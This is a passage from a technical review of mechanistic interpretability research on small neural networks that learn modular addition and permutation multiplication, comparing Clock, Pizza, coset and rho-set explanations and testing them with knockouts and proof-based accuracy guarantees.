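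In the main network of Yip and colleagues, which had 512 hidden neurons and four key frequencies, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks, but not all.

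The main network's full logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86, although its fixed attention prevents it from running a Clock. In the part of the logits that comes from the ReLU's absolute value, the Pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock. The full logits fitted the Clock better because most neurons also carry a small second wave at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), the same correction that the companion circles supply.

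The Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| varies between 0 and 1. Subtracting 0.42 cos(w(a − b)) from it would narrow its range to between 0.42 and 0.72. The Clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variance in the logits, up from about 80%, making the corrected Pizza nearly indistinguishable from a Clock by its logits.

This also explains why the two papers seem to conflict. Zhong and colleagues fitted the logits after isolating one circle, which removes the companion. Their networks probably also had weaker corrections. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay shrinks the companions late in training, and they used a weight decay of 2, whereas Yip and colleagues used 0.01. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported is therefore compatible with either a Clock or a corrected Pizza.

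### Embeddings placed side by side

A network without attention does not have to add the two embeddings. It can receive them side by side, with separate weights for a and b, and each hidden neuron can then have one phase for a and another for b:

ReLU[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)], with output weight cos(wc + φ + ψ).

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that the relation between φ and ψ determines the shape formed by the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. If the two phases are always equal, the points fill the two-dimensional disc of the Pizza. If they vary independently, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which spans four dimensions here. Their trained networks matched this prediction. Networks that add the embeddings produced the same flat disc as the two downloaded transformers mentioned earlier. In networks that take the embeddings side by side, four dimensions each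 accounted for about 25% of the variance.

The torus removes the Pizza's weakness, the factor involving a − b, without any companion circles. Increasing a by 1 has the same effect on the neurons' activity as increasing every φ by w. If φ is spread evenly and independently of ψ, the collection of neurons looks the same after the shift, except that all the output waves have moved by w, so the peak moves from c to c + 1. The same holds for b, so on average the logits can depend only on a + b − c. This average is a positive multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's formula, although no part of the network directly multiplies a feature of a by a feature of b.

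*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with random, independent phases and this output rule, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves the same for idealized networks built from cosine waves and for those built from square waves, which switch between two values. The exact shape of the wave therefore matters less than its period and phase.

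Experimental results are consistent with this. When Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer networks on embeddings placed side by side, distance irrelevance was generally very high, and the logits of an isolated circle resembled a Clock's but were not the same. They did not explain these networks, but the torus is a good explanation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) used side-by-side inputs with two hidden layers and p = 31, and found the same Fourier computation, not the Pizza, under every learning rule that led to grokking.

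A second hidden layer may also contribute very little. Zhong and colleagues examined a two-hidden-layer network that added its embeddings. The first layer used the Pizza algorithm, with 44 neurons for one of the circles. Most inputs to the second layer's ReLUs were positive, so those ReLUs changed almost nothing. Removing them left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss.

### One algorithm or several?

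McCracken and colleagues argue that all these circuits carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. When the modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor above 1, the exact theorem lets one add modulo each factor separately and combine the results. On a 12-hour clock, for example, one can add remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The number 10 leaves remainders 1 and 2, and the number 3 leaves 0 and 3. Adding each pair and taking remainders again gives 1 and 1, and the only hour with those two remainders is 1. The hours that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one hour that lies in both cosets.

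With a prime modulus, approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers, take the place of exact ones. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active on one run, neurons with different frequencies are active on different runs, and the logits are highest where the runs overlap. The template predicts that if the frequencies are random and equally strong, the number needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Substituting p = 59 into the theorem behind this prediction shows that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer, which scores 4, beats every wrong one by more than 0.4.

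Trained networks fit this fairly well. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically with the modulus over a wide range, and most of Yip and colleagues' networks had three to five. If each of the three modules in Liu and colleagues' length-penalized network held one frequency, that network would therefore have a typical number. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses every available frequency. Adding either a learned embedding or another layer reduces the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

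In a test of the underlying description, replacing neurons with fitted waves generally left accuracy intact across one to four layers. Sums of a wave in a and a wave in b were enough at every depth in plain networks, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The coset part of the account adds less, because the definition of an approximate coset allows runs of almost any length, and a neuron whose input is a single wave in each number is almost automatically active on such a run.

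*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes how neurons combine as majority voting. It covers networks with one hidden layer that add their two inputs, mainly for p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron gives a biased vote that depends on its frequency and phase. When the phases are evenly spread, the biases cancel and the common signal remains. The networks used all 11 frequencies, as one would expect without a learned embedding.

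The paper works out the resulting logits for a squared activation in place of the ReLU. The Pizza's factor then becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), and multiplying it by cos(w(a + b − c)) gives

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

Summed over all frequencies, each term becomes a spike. The tallest is at the right answer, and two others, half as high, are at 2a and 2b. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the tallest spike is at 13 and the false ones are at 20 and 6. The Pizza's factor causes the false spikes, which are harmless as long as the logits are large enough.

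The most informative experiment in that paper replaces the activation function after training. A network trained with ReLU kept 100% accuracy when the researchers replaced ReLU with |x|, x² or x⁴. Its accuracy fell to 4%, about chance, with x and was no better with x³. The network depends on the even part of the function, which treats x and −x alike.

This weakens the contrast between multiplying and taking absolute values. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², and the network can use a square and an absolute value interchangeably. The Pizza algorithm looks like an imperfect way of multiplying that leaves an unwanted dependence on a − b. Companion circles reduce that dependence, and independent phases remove it.

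### Where the accounts agree

| Work | Networks | Frequencies used | How a and b combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Transformers, mainly one layer and p = 113 | Five in the main network | Products from attention and the ReLU layer |
| Zhong and colleagues | Transformers with fixed to ordinary attention, and some plain networks, p = 59 | Three main circles in the Pizza example | Clock or Pizza, depending on attention and width |
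| Yip and colleagues | One-layer transformers with fixed attention, p = 59 | Mostly three to five | Numerical integration by ReLU neurons |
| McCracken and colleagues | Plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, many moduli | Logarithmic in p, or all of them | Overlapping approximate cosets |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Plain networks and transformers with one to three layers, p = 59 | Analysed one at a time | Disc or torus, depending on phases |
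| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | One hidden layer, added inputs, mainly p = 23 | All 11 | Majority vote using the even part of the activation |

For networks with fixed attention or none, these accounts fit together closely. Most neurons have one main frequency. A neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, or twice the input phase when the two are equal. The outputs of many neurons with different phases add up to a cosine that peaks at the right answer, and integration and voting are two descriptions of this sum. Several frequencies together separate the right answer from the others.

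Researchers still disagree about how transformers with ordinary attention add modulo a prime. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. As evidence, they cite the disc they found in a downloaded Clock network and note that this network's neurons, like those of a Pizza, are most active when a and b are close together. High distance irrelevance doesn't refute their conclusion, because a corrected Pizza would also score high.

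Gradient symmetricity is harder to explain away. Any network that depends only on the sum of the two embeddings must score close to 100%, however many corrections it contains, but Zhong and colleagues' ordinary-attention network scored 33%. Its attention must therefore do something that depends on the individual inputs. This could be the Clock's multiplication or a smaller adjustment to a computation that is otherwise a Pizza. One could test this by freezing the attention weights of a trained Clock network at their average values and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

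## What did length-penalized training find on modular addition, and does it match?

Liu and colleagues describe one length-penalized network for modular addition in detail. A drawing of its connections looks like a tree with three roots. They plotted its embeddings and removed parts of it, but this did not establish how the network combines a with b.

### Three modules

The network concatenates the 32 embedding values for a with the 32 for b and passes them through two hidden layers. Liu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the pairs for 20,000 steps. In the journal version, they repeated the training with five random seeds and got 100% accuracy every time, as they did with no penalty and with plain L1.

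The penalty changed the wiring. Newman's method scores a network by how much more of its connection weight lies within groups of neurons than one would expect by chance. The average score was 0.194 with no penalty, 0.435 with plain L1 and 0.535 with BIMT.

In the network that Liu and colleagues drew, three modules run in parallel from the embeddings to the answers. The embeddings feeding modules A and B each form a two-dimensional circle, aligned with single neurons. Those feeding module C form a three-dimensional shape that they call a bow tie.

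Removing module A cut accuracy from 100% to 15.25%. Removing B cut it to 29.33%, and removing C to 33.67%. Guessing would score 1.7%. The three accuracies after removal match 531, 1,021 and 1,172 correct pairs out of all 3,481, but don't match whole numbers of pairs in the training set or the held-out set, so Liu and colleagues probably tested on every pair.

### Are the modules voting?

Liu and colleagues found these drops surprising. They conclude that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction".

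A literal majority vote doesn't fit the numbers. Suppose each module voted for one answer, and the answer with at least two votes won. For the network to be right on every pair, at least two modules would have to vote correctly each time. At least one of the three possible knockouts would then leave two correct votes. The three accuracies after knockout would therefore add up to at least 100%, even if every tied vote went wrong. In fact they add up to 78%. (This assumes that removing one module doesn't change the votes of the others.)

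The term "error correction" fits this network better in a looser sense. The modules add their scores, and the total can be right even when no single module is. This resembles the account of McCracken and colleagues, in which each frequency favours a set of candidates and the right answer lies where the sets overlap. With one module missing, several candidates could remain in the overlap. Error correction usually means that a system still works after losing one part, and this network doesn't.

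### An exact Clock would survive a knockout

The obvious explanation for the drops is that each module holds one frequency, and that two frequencies are too few. But this is wrong if the network computes its cosines exactly. Liu and colleagues don't report the frequencies of their modules, so take the three main ones that Zhong and colleagues found in their Pizza network. If all have equal strength, the Clock formula gives these scores:

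| Frequencies present | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 3 and 17 | 2 | 1.860 | 0.140 |
| 3 and 44 | 2 | 1.856 | 0.144 |
| 17 and 44 | 2 | 1.664 | 0.336 |
| 3, 17 and 44 | 3 | 1.936 | 1.064 |

Removing one frequency cuts the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer by between 68% and 87%. With only frequencies 3 and 17 left, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 21 places away from the right one and score almost as high. But the right answer still scores highest for every pair, so accuracy would stay at 100%. The same would be true with any single frequency left.

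The exact Pizza formula leads to the same conclusion. Its distance factor never quite reaches zero for p = 59, so each frequency still gives the right answer the highest score, even if only by a tiny amount.

A knockout should reduce confidence. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested this with idealized networks that add modulo 23, holding the number of neurons and the size of the weights fixed. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two and 0.029 with four. Nanda and colleagues also found that loss rose when they deleted single frequencies from their transformer. Neither result implies that accuracy should fall to 15%.

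### What could cause the collapse?

One possible explanation for the errors is that the Pizza algorithm is weak on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on a circle. For about 13% of pairs, a given frequency has less than a fifth of its full strength. With two modules left, at least one of them would be that weak for about a quarter of the pairs, and small errors could then change the answer. But the knockouts caused errors on 66% to 85% of pairs, so this weakness would explain too few of the errors.

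Dead zones are also unlikely in this architecture. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run of Sager and colleagues' networks, which have a similar layout. That is far higher than in a Pizza network and even higher than in Zhong and colleagues' Clock network.

Imprecise cosines are a more plausible cause. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for weights that solve the task, and notes that the solution is approximate and improves as the network gets wider. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows where the error comes from when the activation function is a square. If a neuron has phase φ, its contribution to the score of c is proportional to

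cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ),

multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. Only the first term is useful. The other two cancel when many neurons have evenly spread phases. With 128 neurons whose phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 for a uniform guess among 23 answers. A network with few active neurons has less chance to cancel the unwanted terms.

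Zhong and colleagues saw something similar in their Clock network. When they isolated one circle, the score of the right answer varied with a + b, although the formula predicts no such variation. They suggest that the final step, which turns the summed angle into scores, is imperfect.

In the example with three frequencies, the three modules together are always right if every module's score for every answer is within 0.17 of its exact value. Two modules are guaranteed to be right only if the errors stay below 0.035 to 0.084, depending on which two remain. A network can therefore be accurate enough to work with three modules but not with two.

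Random errors alone still don't quite explain these accuracies. Suppose each module adds an independent, normally distributed error to every score. By a rough calculation, if the errors were large enough to reduce frequencies 3 and 17 to 34% accuracy, all three frequencies together would get only about three-quarters of the pairs right. The real network scored 100% with all three modules, which suggests that their errors partly cancel.

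Training could easily produce errors that cancel, because the loss depends only on the total score. One module can favour certain answers as long as the other modules, or the output biases, offset this. Removing that module leaves the offset behind, which biases the network towards the wrong answers. Replacing the module's activity with its average, instead of setting it to zero, could test for this. Liu and colleagues don't specify which they did.

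Each difference a − b occurs in 59 pairs, and so does each sum a + b. The number of correct pairs would therefore be a multiple of 59 if errors depended only on the difference, as with pure dead zones, or only on the sum, as with a fixed bias towards certain answers. The count without A is 531, which is 9 × 59, though with three counts there is about a 5% chance that at least one would be a multiple by luck. The counts without B and C are not multiples of 59, so at least those two knockouts caused errors that depended on both the sum and the difference. A mixture of imprecise cosines and learned biases seems the best explanation, but confirming it would require the individual predictions.

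### Is the bow tie a curve with two frequencies?

Module C departs most clearly from the textbook picture of circles. If its three embedding neurons all carried waves of the same frequency, each wave would be a combination of the same cosine and sine, so the 59 points would lie on a flat ellipse whatever the waves' strengths and phases. If the embedding really is a bow tie, at least one of the neurons must carry a second frequency.

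We can only guess which frequency it carries. The simplest candidate is twice the main frequency, because the points (sin t, sin 2t) trace a figure of eight. Adding cos t as a third coordinate gives a three-dimensional loop that looks like a bow tie from one side.

The companion circles in ordinarily trained Pizza networks and the second waves that Yip and colleagues found are both precedents. Those second waves had twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons across their networks. A network with side-by-side inputs doesn't need such waves to repair dead zones, so they would probably serve another purpose, such as separating the answers better.

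A distorted wave would also contain extra frequencies. For example, a square wave of frequency k, like those in the idealized networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, contains waves at 3k, 5k and so on.

The knockouts don't settle the question. If C held two strong frequencies, removing it should have done the most damage, but it did the least. The second wave might be weak, or C as a whole might contribute less to the scores than A and B.

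A bow tie does not by itself show that a network was trained with the length penalty, whatever its frequencies, because some of Zhong and colleagues' transformers also had looping embeddings. They also found that networks with one hidden layer were more likely to have non-circular embeddings when they concatenated their inputs than when they added them. A discrete Fourier transform of C's three embedding neurons, each a list of only 59 numbers, would show which frequencies are present.

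### Other seeds and a repeated motif

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the wiring depends on the starting weights. Before training, they added random noise to the weights, with a standard deviation as small as 0.000001. The modules mostly stayed in the same places, but the connections from the second hidden layer to the answers changed considerably. Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can send a network towards a different solution.

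Different random seeds gave more varied drawings with two common features. One was a usually odd number of modules, which Liu and colleagues treat as evidence that the modules vote. This evidence is weak because an odd number of voters avoids ties when each voter picks one of two options, but these modules add up numerical scores for 59 answers, and such totals almost never tie.

The other feature was a motif that appeared many times between the hidden layers, in which three neurons in the first layer connect to one in the second. Liu and colleagues don't explain it, but there is a simple way in which three neurons could compute a function of a + b. Suppose their inputs are

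cos(wa + θ) + cos(wb − θ), with θ = 0°, 120° and 240°.

The three inputs add up to zero, and their squares add up to 3 + 3cos(w(a + b)). An activation function that behaves like a straight line plus a square would therefore give the second-layer neuron a constant plus a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). Three is the smallest number of equally weighted neurons for which this works. Shifting the phase for a moves the peak, so other copies of the motif could respond most strongly to other sums.

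With ReLUs, the result is only approximate. The three outputs add up to 2|cos(w(a + b)/2)| times a factor between 0.87 and 1 that depends on a − b. Errors of roughly this size could be harmless with three modules but harmful with two. The motif would be a simple way to produce the Clock's cosines without attention, but it would not work if the network added the two embeddings, since it needs opposite phases for a and b. This explanation is conjecture, and measuring whether the three neurons' phases are 120° apart would test it.

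The sensitivity to starting weights makes it harder to generalize from one drawing. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues list it as a limitation and call for theory that sorts networks into equivalence classes, to separate superficial changes from fundamental ones. Some of that theory already exists for modular addition. Changing the phases of a ring's neurons together, or multiplying all the frequencies by the same number, doesn't change the algorithm. The changes near the output might also be superficial, with second-layer neurons peaking at different sums, or they could reflect different ways of combining a with b. A drawing alone doesn't distinguish the two.

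### Comparing the circuits level by level

| Level | Length-penalized network compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| Answers | Match, with 100% accuracy |
| Logits | Unknown, since there is no published fit to the Clock or Pizza formula |
| Features | Partial match, with two circles and a curve that may mix frequencies |
| Nonlinear step | Unknown, since there are no published tests of how a and b combine |

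The features match to a limited extent. The two circles indicate that the network found the same kind of wave-based solution as ordinarily trained networks. But Liu and colleagues give no Fourier spectrum for the embeddings or the output weights, where the length penalty seems most likely to change the features.

The paper doesn't report gradient symmetricity or distance irrelevance either, so its results can't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The architecture makes something like a Clock more likely. But because the network has separate weights for each input, its gradient symmetricity could be low even if it never directly multiplied a feature of *a* by a feature of *b*. Distance irrelevance and the phases of the first-layer neurons would be more informative.

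Differences in architecture also complicate comparison with the best-understood ordinary networks, which are transformers that combine the two inputs through attention. The networks of Sager and colleagues are closer in design, but they add modulo 31. If the length-penalized network has an unusual nonlinear step, the cause could be the side-by-side inputs or the second hidden layer rather than the penalty.

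The best control would be the same network trained without a length penalty. Liu and colleagues trained this network both with no penalty and with plain L1, but published only its accuracy and modularity. The missing measurements would take little computing. KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)* provides the paper's code, including a notebook for this experiment, and each example runs on a single ordinary processor, usually within minutes. A new run might not reproduce modules A, B and C exactly, because training is sensitive to tiny changes. But a few dozen runs with each penalty would show whether length-penalized networks differ systematically in their frequencies, phases and distance irrelevance.

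## How do ordinarily trained networks multiply permutations?

Researchers disagree mainly about one step of modular addition, the one that combines a with b, but for permutations they disagree about the whole computation. Three teams trained almost identical networks on permutations and explained them in three different ways. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks multiply matrices, while Stander and colleagues concluded that they keep track of cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both teams had seen part of a more specific structure involving ρ-sets.

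All three teams worked mainly on S₅, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. No nonlinear function separates the embeddings from the hidden layer, so one can merge the two and describe each neuron i by three lists of 120 numbers. The list lᵢ gives the neuron's input from each possible a, rᵢ gives its input from each possible b, and uᵢ gives its effect on each candidate answer c. The score of c is then

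score(c) = Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU[lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b)],

plus, in some of the networks, a constant for each c. The dispute is about what patterns these lists follow and why the sum is largest at c = ab.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues call their algorithm group composition via representations. It has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some irrep ρ.
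2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The output weights hold ρ(c⁻¹) for every candidate, and the score of c is the character χ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

A network can do this with several irreps at once and add the scores. The main S₅ network used two, the one-dimensional sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep.

Several results support this. The characters of those two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with that approximation reduced the loss by 70%. The two irreps also accounted for nearly all of the input weights and 94% of the output weights. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep and two were never active. Deleting the standard irrep's ρ(ab) from the hidden activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 for a uniform guess among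 120 answers. Deleting the parts that depend on a alone or b alone made no difference.

Most of the 50 networks trained with different seeds used two irreps, typically sign and standard. Some used the other four-dimensional irrep or one of the two five-dimensional ones, and none used the six-dimensional one.

The weak point is step 2. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each +1 or −1, then

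|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st,

and two ReLUs make each absolute value. For the standard irrep, they left the multiplication as a black box. They gave a recipe that multiplies two numbers exactly with four ReLUs, provided both numbers are −1, 0 or 1. But multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 products, so the recipe would need 256 neurons, twice as many as the network had. They suggested that the network uses a more efficient method but didn't identify one.

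They did recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activity almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they first projected the activity onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab). The projected activity is therefore a linear combination of those entries, and one can usually recover the entries from it regardless of how the network produced it.

### Keeping track of cosets

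Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ with the same set-up. They plotted the inputs to single neurons and found that the lists l and r took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this, they compared the variance within cosets with the variance over the whole group. Grouping by the cosets of the best-fitting subgroup reduced the variance for more than 99.2% of neurons, and for the vast majority less than a millionth of the variance remained.

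Their example is a neuron that concerns object 5 and place 1. Suppose b sends object 5 to place i, and a then moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The neuron's two inputs are:

| Place (i or j) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(a), which depends on j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| r(b), which depends on i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(i − j), and i = j exactly when ab sends object 5 to place 1. The ReLU makes the neuron active only when i is greater than j, so a second neuron with the signs reversed handles the cases where i is less than j. Together the two neurons compute 2|i − j|, which is zero when i = j and positive otherwise.

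The output weights then lower the scores of the 24 candidates that send object 5 to place 1. If the network has neurons for all 25 combinations of an object and a place, they lower the score of every wrong answer at least once and never lower the score of the right one. As noted earlier, knowing where a and b each send object 5 would not be enough, so the neuron uses different cosets for its two inputs. The coset for b depends on where b puts object 5, and the coset for a depends on which object a brings to place 1.

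Removing the neurons that didn't follow cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and lowered it only to 99% and 98% in the other two. Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways whose effects their account predicts, and the results matched the predictions. For example, the account predicts that reversing the sign of both inputs will do no harm, because a sum of zero stays zero, but that reversing only one will severely harm performance. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value even lowered the average loss, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

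They made several arguments against matrix multiplication:

- They found no irrep matrices in the weights, and no sign of the hidden layer multiplying any, except for the sign irrep.
- Nothing in the matrix account predicts that neurons should be constant on cosets.
- S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, so the two descriptions can't be equivalent. Neurons tied to one subgroup of order 10 used one five-dimensional irrep in some runs and the other in others, yet worked in the same way.
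- Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons tied to different but related subgroups, which often share an irrep, the correlation was about zero.
- The matrix account doesn't predict that an absolute value should lower the loss.

The last two are weak. Neurons that handled different entries of the same matrix could also have uncorrelated output weights. The absolute value result follows from the fact that ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. The x term contributes only terms that depend on a alone or b alone, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that deleting such terms changes nothing. Switching to |x| therefore doubles the useful part of every score. In a network that is almost always right, doubling the scores roughly squares the loss, and the square of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is 4 × 10⁻¹², within about a factor of ten of the measured value.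 This drop in loss is equally expected whether the network multiplies matrices or uses cosets.

The observation that the neurons are constant on cosets is harder to answer. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed clusters of cosets in a plot of their embeddings, but because the plotting method is partly random, they doubted that the clusters meant anything. Stander and colleagues, conversely, said they couldn't explain why each of their neurons used only one irrep, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

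### Projections of ρ-sets

Wu and colleagues took both regularities as facts and asked which lists of numbers satisfy both. A list that uses only one irrep and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup must be a projection of a ρ-set, by the following argument for left cosets (the one for right cosets is its mirror image):

1. Let f be the list, H the subgroup and k the number of its cosets. Multiplying by g shuffles the cosets, so each g corresponds to a k × k shuffle matrix. Starting from the coordinate vector that marks H, this matrix produces the vector that marks gH. Taking the dot product with the k values of f then gives f(g).
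2. The k-dimensional space splits into irreps, so f splits into a sum with one term per irrep.
3. Since f uses only the irrep ρ, every other term is zero. What remains is f(g) = v·ρ(g)s, where s is the part of H's marker that lies in ρ's block and v is a fixed vector.
4. The shuffle matrices permute the k markers, so ρ permutes the parts of the markers that lie in its block. Those parts form a ρ-set, and f measures how far each of them extends in the direction v.

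The example neuron fits this. A list that depends only on where object 5 goes can mix the trivial and standard irreps, but the neuron's values of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero, so its trivial part is zero. If the values were 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3, the neuron would still be constant on cosets but would use both irreps. Conversely, the character of the standard irrep uses a single irrep but isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup except the trivial one, because it reaches its maximum only at the identity.

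For one list taken alone, then, the ρ-set description is just the two earlier observations combined. What Wu and colleagues added is how the lists fit together. In the networks that they could explain, all the neurons for one irrep share the same vector v. Each neuron also has two vectors s and t from a ρ-set B, every pair (s, t) occurs with the same total weight, and the output list follows from s and t. Up to scale, the neurons for one irrep contribute

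score(c) = −Σ (s·ρ(c)t) · ReLU[s·ρ(a)v − v·ρ(b)t],

where the sum runs over all pairs s, t in B. Since ρ(a) and ρ(b) only permute B, one can relabel the pairs and move a and b out of the ReLU:

score(c) = −Σ (s·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)t) · ReLU[v·(s − t)].

The score now depends only on the permutation g = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Every pair (a, b) therefore produces the same set of scores, and the correct answer scores highest by the same margin.

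For the standard irrep of S₅, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, one per object, and v amounts to five numbers v₁ to v₅ that add up to zero. The formula then reduces to

score(c) = constant − Σⱼ ReLU(v_g(j) − vⱼ).

Each term penalizes moving j to a place with a higher value. For the right answer, g moves nothing, so the penalty is zero. For any other candidate, g moves something, so if the five values are all different, some differences are nonzero. Since the differences add up to zero, at least one must be positive, and the candidate loses points. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, a candidate loses 2 points if g swaps two neighbouring places and 8 if g swaps the first and the last.

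This solution uses 25 neurons, about a tenth of what entry-by-entry matrix multiplication would need. Each neuron computes a value that is zero whenever the corresponding entry of the 5 × 5 shuffle matrix is 1. These values are enough to make the solution exact, though none of them is an entry of ρ(ab).

The formula also explains why the logits look like characters. With the five values above, the character accounts for 53% of the variance in the scores, although the circuit never computes a trace. With any other five values, it accounts for at most 57%. In the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, it accounted for about 79%, excluding the sign irrep's share. That network therefore probably used more than one vector v or a larger ρ-set, and the 25-neuron circuit would describe it only roughly.

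The size of the ρ-sets helps to explain which irreps networks prefer. The standard irrep and its partner are both four-dimensional, but the partner's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so the partner needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Wu and colleagues found that ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often the 50 networks learned them. Each network had only 128 neurons. The six-dimensional irrep would need 400, and no network learned it. One of the five-dimensional irreps would need 144, but some networks learned it, so they must have left out some of the pairs.

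### Testing explanations with proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn each one into a proof that a network is accurate. One can always find a network's accuracy by running it on all 14,400 pairs, but that requires no understanding. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to guarantee the accuracy with less computation. They wrote a program that does this in four steps:

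1. Build an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
2. Work out the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealized network. For ρ-sets, one run is enough, because the margin is the same for every pair.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count a pair as proved correct if the margin is larger than that limit.

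All 100 networks trained on S₅ had perfect accuracy. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, in about a third of the time a full check took. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network.

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, v differed from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, so they may have settled on a poor solution. Wu and colleagues suggest that a shared v is favourable because it gives every question the same margin, as margin-maximization theory predicts for the best solutions. In other networks, some of the pairs (s, t) were missing. These networks may approximate the full sum, much as the addition networks of Yip and colleagues approximate an integral.

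The results were similar for S₄, the group that Liu and colleagues used for length-penalized training. Its ρ-sets include the four corners of a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues extracted directly from the weights. But 48% of the S₄ networks didn't fit the explanation, so nobody fully understands how they work, even though they were trained without a length penalty. Missing pairs were also much more common than for S₅. For the even permutations of five objects, 78% of the networks didn't fit.

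A false explanation can pass a causal intervention, as Wu and colleagues showed by repeating the experiments of Stander and colleagues on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks can't be using exact cosets. Both teams averaged over 128 runs:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
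| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change has the same kind of effect in both columns. Using the absolute value also lowered the loss on addition, from 0.071 to 0.0045, close to the 0.0051 that squaring would give. The two kinds of network may share a looser mechanism, since numbers modulo 53 do have the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues. If so, the interventions support only that looser mechanism, not the specific circuit for S₅.

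A proof is a stricter test because the accuracy it guarantees can't exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. With a wrong explanation, the idealized network is far from the real one or the margin is too small, and the guarantee drops sharply. A vague explanation also gives a poor guarantee, because the program has to use the worst case for anything left unspecified. For example, the coset account doesn't specify how large the neurons' values should be or what the constants added to the scores are for. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without those constants for the coset test, but the guarantee was still zero.

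Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been too harsh, and that translating an informal explanation into a program is an informal step. The 0% result therefore shows only that the coset account is incomplete as stated. Cosets are still relevant, since the ρ-set circuit depends on them.

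Knockouts thus supported two rival explanations of the same kind of network, matrix multiplication and coset counting. The knockouts were sound, but they only established which neurons and directions matter. Both explanations involve mostly the same ones, and they differ in how the neurons work together. The module knockouts in the length-penalized addition network have the same limitation.

### Do networks have to use cosets?

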